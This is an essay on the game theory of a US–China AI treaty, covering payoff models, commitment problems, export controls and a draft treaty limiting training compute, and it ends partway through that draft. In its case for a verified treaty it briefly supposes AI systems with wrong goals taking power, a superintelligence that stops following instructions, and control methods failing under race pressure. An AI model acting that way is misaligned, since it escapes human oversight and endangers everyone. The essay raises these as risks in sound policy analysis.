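# Game Theory, Red Lines and the Prospects for a Global AI Treaty

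## How game theory describes an AI agreement between states

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments would promise not to develop or use AI in ways they consider too dangerous. No such agreement yet binds the two leading powers, the United States and China, and observers disagree about whether one could last. Some expect any treaty to fail because each side would cheat. Others think that a treaty with good inspections would serve each side's interest, that threats could replace a treaty, or that governments should start with a short list of prohibitions. Much of this disagreement concerns what each government wants and what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on the choices of others, can describe both compactly.

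### What an agreement might restrict

One candidate for a limit is the very large training run, in which a developer builds an AI model by passing enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. Engineers often measure compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 100 days. The run then takes 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty could set a ceiling at a number like this, and a state that wanted to exceed it would need the buildings, chips and electricity. The ceiling would need regular revision, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

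An agreement could instead name capabilities, meaning things that no system should be able to do. Proposals of this kind mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. (The second word needs care in current diplomacy. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping have agreed to say "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), so in their joint business the phrase covers AI of every kind.)

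Finally, an agreement could prohibit particular uses of AI without restricting the technology itself. Many proposals restrict both capabilities and uses. *L'IA corre troppo* (Fera, 2026) describes an appeal that Nobel peace laureates approved in Rome on 4 December 2026. The laureates want a binding United Nations treaty that limits what systems can do and bans full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. They also want to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and any further integration of AI into the command of nuclear weapons, with an international agency to enforce the rules.

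The choice among these objects matters because governments differ in how much they would give up under each and how easily they could check on one another. A ban on AI in nuclear command does little to reduce a state's commercial lead, while a ceiling on training runs could reduce it a great deal.

### Why the agreement has to be self-enforcing

An agreement between great powers lasts only while each of them would rather keep it than break it. Game theorists call such an agreement self-enforcing. A firm that breaks a contract can expect a court to order damages and officials to collect them, but governments that sign a treaty have no such backing. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto either measure. States can also leave treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined,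 lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The term "self-enforcing" can mislead, because such an agreement may well have inspectors, penalties and a permanent staff. But it has no outside enforcer, so the parties must run the inspections and impose the penalties themselves, and they will do so only where that is also in their interest. Similarly, the laureates' proposed agency could act against a great power only as far as other powers were willing to support it.

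In this debate, verification is how the parties check one another's compliance, and breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Verification protects a state only if it reveals a breakout while that state can still respond.

### Four payoffs

The simplest model has two states, A and B. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, either to restrain (hold back dangerous AI development) or to race (press ahead). Each state attaches a payoff to every possible result: a number for how much it values that outcome with all things counted, including its security, its wealth, its standing at home and the chance of a disaster that nobody can contain. Four letters cover the possibilities. T is the payoff to a state that races while the other restrains, C the payoff to each when both restrain, R the payoff to each when both race, and S the payoff to a state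 that restrains while the other races. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation, which is C in this notation.)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | C, C | S, T |
| A races | T, S | R, R |

In each cell A's payoff comes first and B's second.

Officials talk about these outcomes without using the letters. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump had long insisted that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China to lead, which is a fear of S. Trump's rivalry with China also appears in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs, which says that both countries seem to believe they must outdo each other to become the world's dominant military and economic power. That belief combines a hope for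 T with a fear of S. According to KJZZ, when Trump announced in November 2026 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, his reason was that the technology "may be too super". He might have been worried about R, the outcome in which both sides rush. The same concern might equally lower T, since a system that escapes control could harm a country that built it alone.

A's best choice depends only on two comparisons, each of which takes B's choice as given. A compares C with T if B restrains, and S with R if B races. Comparing C with R shows whether the two states have anything to gain from an agreement, and all the games below assume that they do (C > R).

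Two definitions are used to make predictions from these comparisons. A choice is dominant if it gives a player more than the alternative whatever the other player does. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. One can find the equilibria of a small table by checking each of the four cells to see whether either state would do better by switching while the other's choice stays fixed. If neither would, the cell is an equilibrium. An equilibrium can be miserable for every state in it and still persist, because no state can improve its own outcome by acting alone.

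### Three orders, three games

The numbers in this table are invented, but any four payoffs in the same order would make the same cells equilibria.

| Game | Order | Example | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | T=4, C=3, R=2, S=1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Assurance game | C > T > R > S | C=4, T=3, R=2, S=1 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain; both race |
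| Chicken | T > C > S > R | T=4, C=3, S=2, R=1 | Race | Restrain | A races and B restrains; B races and A restrains |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. In the AI version, states A and B each choose between racing and restraint. If B chooses restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Racing is A's dominant strategy because A does better by racing whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had chosen restraint.

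If governments face this game, an agreement has to change the payoffs, and the table shows by how much. A signed promise leaves them as they were. More trust does not help either, because a state that is certain of the other's restraint gets its highest payoff, T, by racing. Suppose that verification is good enough for the other side to detect a breakout early and respond, so that a lone racer enjoys its lead only briefly. T might then fall from 4 to 2.5. C, at 3, would now exceed T, making mutual restraint an equilibrium. Mutual racing would remain one too, because a state facing a racer would still prefer 2 to 1. To remove that second equilibrium, the parties would also have to raise S above R, for instance by ensuring that a state that had restrained itself could catch up quickly. With T at 2.5 and S at, say, 2.2, restraint would be the dominant choice. Lowering T makes a treaty stable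 once both sides are keeping it, but a state that expects the other to race has a reason to restrain itself only if S is above R.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in which the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to chase a hare alone. In this game, a state most prefers mutual restraint. It might believe, for example, that a superintelligent system would endanger whoever built it, so that even winning the race would be worse than not having one. But it still fears being the only one to hold back. Each state's best choice is to do what the other does, so two governments that both want restraint can end up racing because neither is sure the other will hold back.

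How sure must they be? Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of pC + (1 − p)S, and racing gives pT + (1 − p)R. Restraint is the better choice when

p > (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

With the example numbers, the right-hand side is 1/2, so A restrains if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If being left behind is far worse, with S at −7 and the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold rises to 9/10. The states are still playing the same game, with the same equilibria, because the order of the payoffs hasn't changed, but each needs more reassurance because the size of one payoff has. A government could then sincerely prefer mutual restraint, think the other side 80% likely to comply, and still race.

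Communication can help in this game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one purpose of talking to China about AI was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Such steps could raise each side's estimate of p. They would have much less effect on a government that wanted to race whatever the other did, and Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

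In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. When the game is applied to AI, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both states, worse even than falling behind. A state therefore prefers to give way if it is sure the other will race, and to race if it expects the other to give way. The equilibria are unequal, with one state leading and the other accepting second place. Both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but restraint is not stable because either could gain by racing while the other holds back.

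Chicken is dangerous because each side tries to make the other yield. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still steer. A government might similarly commit so much money and prestige to AI that nobody could imagine it turning back. If both governments do this at once, they both race, which is the worst outcome. They may also reach that outcome by misjudging each other. With the example numbers, a state that thinks the other is equally likely to restrain or race has no reason to prefer either choice. If both states then choose at random with equal odds, they both race one time in four. An agreement would have to make the lead less attractive, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or settle peacefully who goes first and what the other state receives in return.

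In the remaining combination, C exceeds T and S exceeds R. A state with those preferences restrains itself whatever the other does, so two such states need no treaty, though they might sign one anyway.

### What the small table leaves out

The three games assume that both states rank the outcomes in the same way, but real states may not. Suppose A has the preferences of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race too. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which both race, even though A would prefer that neither did. If A instead has the preferences of chicken, it gives way, and B leads alone. A government therefore needs to know how the other state ranks the outcomes, but it can only infer this from statements and conduct. Statements are easy to make whether or not they are true, and conduct may look the same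 in different games. For example, a state that is racing may build data centres whether its motive is ambition or fear.

A government is also not a single player with a settled list of payoffs. KJZZ described a split within Trump's cabinet over selling advanced chips to China, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring sales and Bessent taking a harder line. Officials in such an argument are partly disagreeing about what T and S are worth, and the state's apparent ranking of outcomes can change when one of them gains influence with the president or when voters replace the president.

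The model also treats a long contest as a single choice. In practice, states choose repeatedly and can respond to what happened last time, so they can reward compliance and retaliate against cheating. They can also restrain themselves partially, and more than two of them can build or buy advanced AI. These omissions matter less here than they might seem to, because the table's two main comparisons survive in more elaborate models. A state always has to weigh what it gains by cheating on a partner who complies (C against T) and what it loses by complying with a partner who cheats (S against R).

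### Two meanings of "red line"

People who argue about AI agreements often speak of red lines, and they use the phrase in two senses.

In the first sense, a red line is a shared prohibition, in which several states accept that none of them will do a certain thing. The laureates are appealing for red lines of this kind. Fera reports that they want their treaty to build on an earlier document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and the limits they list would apply to every party alike. A shared prohibition defines what counts as restraint in the table, so each side can tell which choice the other has made. This helps in an assurance game, where both governments want to find a way to show restraint together. In a prisoner's dilemma, the prohibition alone achieves nothing, for the same reason that a signed promise does not.

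In the second sense, a red line is a threat. One state announces that if another takes a certain step, it will respond, perhaps with sanctions, sabotage or force. The other state need not agree to anything, and the rule need not bind the state that issues it. A government could, for instance, warn a rival against starting a training run above some size while continuing large runs of its own. Such a threat aims to lower T. In the prisoner's dilemma with T at 4, a response that takes 2 from the racer's payoff leaves it with 2, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. But the threatened state will count that loss only to the extent that it believes the response would come, and it knows that responding may be damaging or dangerous for the state that made the threat.

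A treaty can combine a shared prohibition with threats if some members also state, in the text or outside it, what they will do to a violator. The distinction is still useful because a shared prohibition breaks down when the parties stop wanting it or cannot agree on whether someone has crossed it, while a threat breaks down when its target decides that the other side is bluffing.

### Where diplomacy stands

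At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced the joint guardrails on 20 November, but KJZZ could report nothing about their content or timing. As of early December, neither government has announced a binding limit on AI development, and Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on its pace. The next occasion is the G20 summit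 on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

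## The case against relying on a treaty

Sceptics expect a signed US–Chinese limit on AI development to hold only until one side sees a chance of a large advantage, even if both leaders meant to keep it. That is also when the other side would need the limit most. Sceptics who write about American policy would rather the United States stay ahead and stop its rivals from catching up.

### A promise the stronger side would not keep

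A state has a commitment problem when it cannot make a promise believable because everyone can see that the state will later have good reason to break it. James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convince the other that he will keep the peace. They understand each other perfectly, so more information would not help. Repeated dealings, which can keep trading firms honest, would not help either, because the victim of a betrayal would be dead and could not retaliate.

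A sudden shift in power puts states in a similar position. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows this with a model that builds on Fearon's. Suppose states A and B share a prize worth 1 a year. They are equally strong, so each takes 0.5. In a war, each would have an even chance of winning the whole prize, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of it. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year to each state, so both prefer to share.

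If a breakout in AI raised A's chance of winning to nine in ten, war would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year to A. A would no longer settle for less, which would leave B with 0.28. A can promise beforehand to go on sharing equally, but B has no reason to believe it. A could also compensate B in advance, but if the breakout is a year away, the most it can hand over is one year's prize. That gives B an extra 0.5 once, against a loss of 0.22 in every later year. If B cares enough about the future, it does better to fight at once for 0.4 a year than to wait for 0.28, although both states would have preferred to keep 0.5 each.

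For very patient states, Powell's condition for this breakdown is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. The left side is what B loses by fighting after the shift instead of before it, and the right side is what fighting costs. With Δ at 0.4, B prefers to act first if war would destroy less than about 29% of the prize.

This reasoning is most damaging to a treaty that lets AI development continue and promises to share the benefits. A treaty that restricts development tries to prevent the shift in power. With d at 0.2, B has a motive to act first only if A's chance of winning could rise by more than 0.25. Inspections would therefore have to expose a breakout while A's gain was still below that level, but they could miss some small violations.

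### Gains that favour the rival

A state may reject a treaty that benefits both sides if the other side gains more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this concern as a formula in 1988. A state's satisfaction with a bargain is U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own direct benefit, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds falling behind. (The payoffs in the earlier tables already include any dislike of falling behind.) Suppose that racing gives states A and B a direct benefit of 2 each, while a treaty would give A 3 and B 5. A's satisfaction is 2 under racing and 3 − 2k under the treaty, so it refuses the treaty if k is above one half.

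In a model that Robert Powell published in 1991, states care only about what they themselves end up with, but unequal gains can still matter because a rival can turn a larger gain into a later military advantage. They block cooperation if the harm from war is low enough to make fighting a real option, and matter much less otherwise. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China ruinous, so relative gains might matter little between them, unless one government expected AI to neutralise the other's nuclear forces.

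Side payments can sometimes make an unequal bargain acceptable to both sides. If B gives 1 to A in the example, each has 4 and A accepts at any value of k. A government might offer access to chips or markets. Military standing is harder to transfer, and two governments that cared only about which of them was ahead would have nothing to trade.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) applies the relative-gains argument to China. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of several semiconductor companies. They argue that Beijing would join an AI agreement only if it expected a comparative advantage. China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, they say, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while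 it tried to speed up. But much would depend on the terms. A high ceiling on training runs would give China room to catch up, while a ceiling at China's present level could preserve the leader's advantage, provided the leader kept its existing systems.

### Unequal compliance

Dodge and Hochberg also claim that American firms would more or less comply with a treaty, because American courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms did not comply. The United States would then be restraining itself alone and would receive payoff S. Dodge and Hochberg assert flatly that Beijing intends to cheat, but they argue from its past conduct and cite no evidence of its plans for an AI treaty.

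Part of their evidence is historical. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and the other parties knew but lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet Union had a very poor record of complying with arms control treaties, and notoriously ran a secret biological weapons programme, while American institutions, in their account, ruled out cheating by Washington. They add that China has benefited from trade agreements while using its national power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations.

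They also point to the trade in chips and computing. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services, which rent out computing time. Chinese customers could also still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud after OpenAI had nominally excluded China. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing these examples, which they then edited.)

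Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. The victors imposed Versailles on a defeated Germany, and since they could see the violations, its failure is better evidence about the difficulty of punishing violations than of detecting them. In the chip cases, buyers evaded American restrictions that China had never accepted, so these cases are weak evidence about how Beijing would treat a commitment of its own. The Soviet record is more relevant because Moscow agreed to those treaties.

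The point about domestic law is serious. An American laboratory that broke a treaty-based statute would have to fear courts, journalists and its own employees, while a Chinese laboratory with the Party's backing might have much less to fear. But domestic law holds the United States to a treaty only while its government chooses to remain a party, and the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Beijing might also sign sincerely and then fail to control provincial officials protecting a local AI company. Whether Beijing backed a violator or failed to control one, American negotiators would be unwise to rely on Chinese domestic enforcement. They would need inspections, which Dodge and Hochberg think cannot work because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

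### Protecting a lead instead

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China and its partners access to chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing, software and skilled people, to press its allies to do the same, and to develop AI as fast as possible. This strategy does not depend on any promise from China. They cite estimates that the West's hold on critical inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think strict controls could achieve the longer figure.

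Protecting a lead also requires good security for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the research or the training run.

The US government's statements in 2025 largely fitted this strategy. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI's opportunities. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). In its July action plan, *Winning the Race*, the White House told agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council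 in September that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

Policy on chips has been less consistent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, relaxed its treatment of certain chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. One condition limited a product's shipments to China and Macau to half the volume going to US customers.

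BIS tightened other controls in a rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips had apparently been able to rent time on them in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give a Chinese company remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1% of the 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example. Most shipments of advanced chips to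 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed it as a way to protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

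Even so, the policy falls well short of the denial that Dodge and Hochberg recommend. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will consider applications under the November rule case by case. The rule also removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced, so removing it may change little in practice, but it hardly suggests a determined effort to keep weights in the United States. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy. If officials may trade a control away in the next negotiation, the lead it protects is not reliable.

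The United States has also kept talking to China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule, but Xi still called for coordination on AI's risks when he met Trump three days after the rule's release, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day. His administration seems to regard controls and talks as compatible.

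### What a lead is worth

A lead is worth less if rivals can copy it quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights anyone could download and which reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. China Focus took the release as confirmation that neither country can keep a lasting monopoly on AI capabilities. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model that is now almost two years old. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones, and they favour tighter controls. If they are right about DeepSeek, securing the Western models' weights would not have prevented the copying, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers.

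The gain from racing depends on how quickly the rival catches up. If the earlier payoffs of T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2 are yearly amounts over ten years, a state that races while its rival restrains gets 4 a year until the rival catches up and 2 a year after that. If catching up takes six months, the racer averages 2.1 a year, less than the 3 it would have received from mutual restraint. Its lead would have to last five years to break even. But this assumes that the rival would have restrained itself. If China would race anyway, the United States has to compare R with S, and even a short lead may be better than falling behind.

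A short lead could also be very valuable if the leader could use it to gain a permanent advantage, such as the ability to disable a rival's forces, before the rival caught up by copying. But the prospect of such a large, rapid shift in power gives the rival reason to act first.

### Racing has its own commitment problem

State B has the same reason to attack first whether State A gains power by cheating on a treaty or by winning an open race. If the United States were about to go from even odds of winning a war to nine in ten, China could not rely on an American promise not to exploit that advantage. It might attack or sabotage the American project before the shift was complete. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

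A gradual shift in power is easier to survive than a sudden one. Suppose each state values next year's prize at nine tenths of this year's. If A's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to 0.9 in a year, the most A can offer B is the entire prize this year and 0.28 of it each year afterwards. That is worth about as much to B as 0.35 every year, so B prefers to fight for 0.4 a year. Now suppose A's chance rises by only 0.08 a year for five years. If B waits a year, it can still fight for about 0.34 a year, so A can persuade it to wait by giving it about 98% of the first year's prize. Smaller shares are enough in later years. A has to give B enough each year to prevent an attack that year, so B doesn't have to trust any promise about the future. Faster development could make a gradual shift abrupt, yet Dodge and Hochberg advise going as fast as possible.

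Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Keeping up with a rival costs money every year, and a state might prefer one war that would end the expense. In the example, a race that costs each state 0.12 a year leaves it with 0.38, slightly less than the 0.4 it expects from fighting.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. It might not know that a breakout was close, and a nuclear war could destroy far more than 29% of what the two countries were contesting. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had often caused wars by itself. He found that even in July 1914, European leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack no matter what they agreed. He thought it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

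But a very destructive war would also weaken the sceptics' argument against trusting A's promise. If war destroyed half the prize, A could expect only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 a year from fighting after its breakout, less than the 0.5 it gets by sharing equally, so it would have no reason to break its promise by force. In this example, war would have to destroy between about 29% and 44% of the prize for A to be able to exploit its lead without giving B a reason to attack first.

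## The case for a verified treaty

Supporters of a treaty can accept much of what the sceptics believe about superintelligence and still conclude that racing to build it would be a mistake. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* against the crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that a US congressional commission on China recommended in November 2024.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

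The case for a crash programme depends on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reason that superintelligence would then have to increase military power too suddenly for rivals to match or obstruct, and stop nuclear-armed states from credibly threatening to retaliate. The other assumption is that governments understand this and act mainly to protect their own survival. If China did not understand it, the United States would have no need to race China. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that either assumption is true, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

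An American race to build superintelligence could start a war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. This is the motive for striking first in Powell's model. Katzke and Futerman add a dilemma about spying. If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and the American lead disappears. If security prevents this, China has more reason to attack. China might not attack if it failed to grasp what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States would also be safe if it could hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time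 for safety.

Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that AI may never be able to shift the balance of power that far, but that adversaries might still take extreme preventive action if they feared it would.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligent system, but they think the case for racing implies a higher risk. A system able to overwhelm the Chinese armed forces could presumably overwhelm the American ones too if it stopped following instructions. A sudden jump in ability would also leave little time to check whether the methods that controlled weaker systems still worked, especially with researchers under pressure to finish first.

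Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. This danger matters less to the Chinese government, which has no liberal democracy to lose, and perhaps not at all to officials who expect to control the system themselves. The risks of war and loss of control are better reasons to think that restraint serves both governments.

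Suppose that the United States has a 60% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers. If these chances are independent, it has about a 31% chance of getting the result it wants. Racing could still be better than letting China build superintelligence alone, so the case for a treaty also depends on showing that both countries could hold back.

### Why each state might hold back

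Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that cares only about national survival. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, it accepts the 10% risk and builds. But if a treaty's inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10%, this government would do better to hold back, even before counting the risk of war.

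Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone (reading the column player's number first in their table). By the earlier formula, a state with these payoffs should restrain itself if it thinks the other is more than one-ninth likely to do the same. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the threshold rises with the harm of being left behind, as in the earlier example, and many who favour racing think that harm would be enormous.

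Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rely less on any single danger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every intellectual field.) They list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
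- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society can no longer recover.
- People hand over control to AI little by little.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each of the five had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, and someone who dismissed one entirely would still put it at about 11%. But only the risk that racing adds is relevant to the decision to race. They assume that racing adds a good deal, because a state in a hurry gives up some safety for speed.

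They also doubt that the other side will race whatever the first side does. They model the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. Racing is the better choice as long as one state's decision has no effect on the other's. If China watches the United States before deciding, and would race with 90% probability after seeing the Americans race, racing gives the United States an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. Restraint gives it 3 times the chance that China also holds back, which is more than 2.2 if that chance exceeds about 73%. But a Chinese government with the same payoffs and only one choice to make would respond to American restraint by racing. The United States could expect a 73% chance of Chinese restraint only if China preferred mutual restraint to racing alone or feared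 losing mutual restraint later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025. That view would be harder to defend now, because Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Three days before Trump announced the joint guardrails, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Neither government can bring that about alone, so Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), is about institutions.

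Those institutions have to start with domestic oversight, because a government cannot prove that it is complying if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which two states first decide how closely to oversee their AI industries, then choose repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Without domestic oversight, neither can make a believable promise, even if both want restraint. Dodge and Hochberg fear that only American firms would comply. A treaty might therefore address this fear by requiring each party to set up registers of compute and audits of data centres before the limits took effect. But in RAND's model, the risk of detection deters cheating less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish it.

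Some officials think verification is impossible. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Its builders could also keep it separate from military computing, so that inspectors would learn few other secrets.

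That separation may be less clean than they suppose. Many AI companies say they want to build AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work, and they also sell general-purpose models to the public. A training run for next year's product might look like a step towards superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, who works on AI treaties, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. His proposal avoids much of this difficulty by counting operations.

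### What one draft treaty would require

Scher belongs to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The team's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes a draft treaty with commentary on each article, offered as an example for negotiators to revise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar draft from If Anyone Builds It, warns that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

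Article I bans the development of superintelligence and any activity that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability inspectors can't test for. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors have to measure computation but don't have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

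Article IV sets the limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

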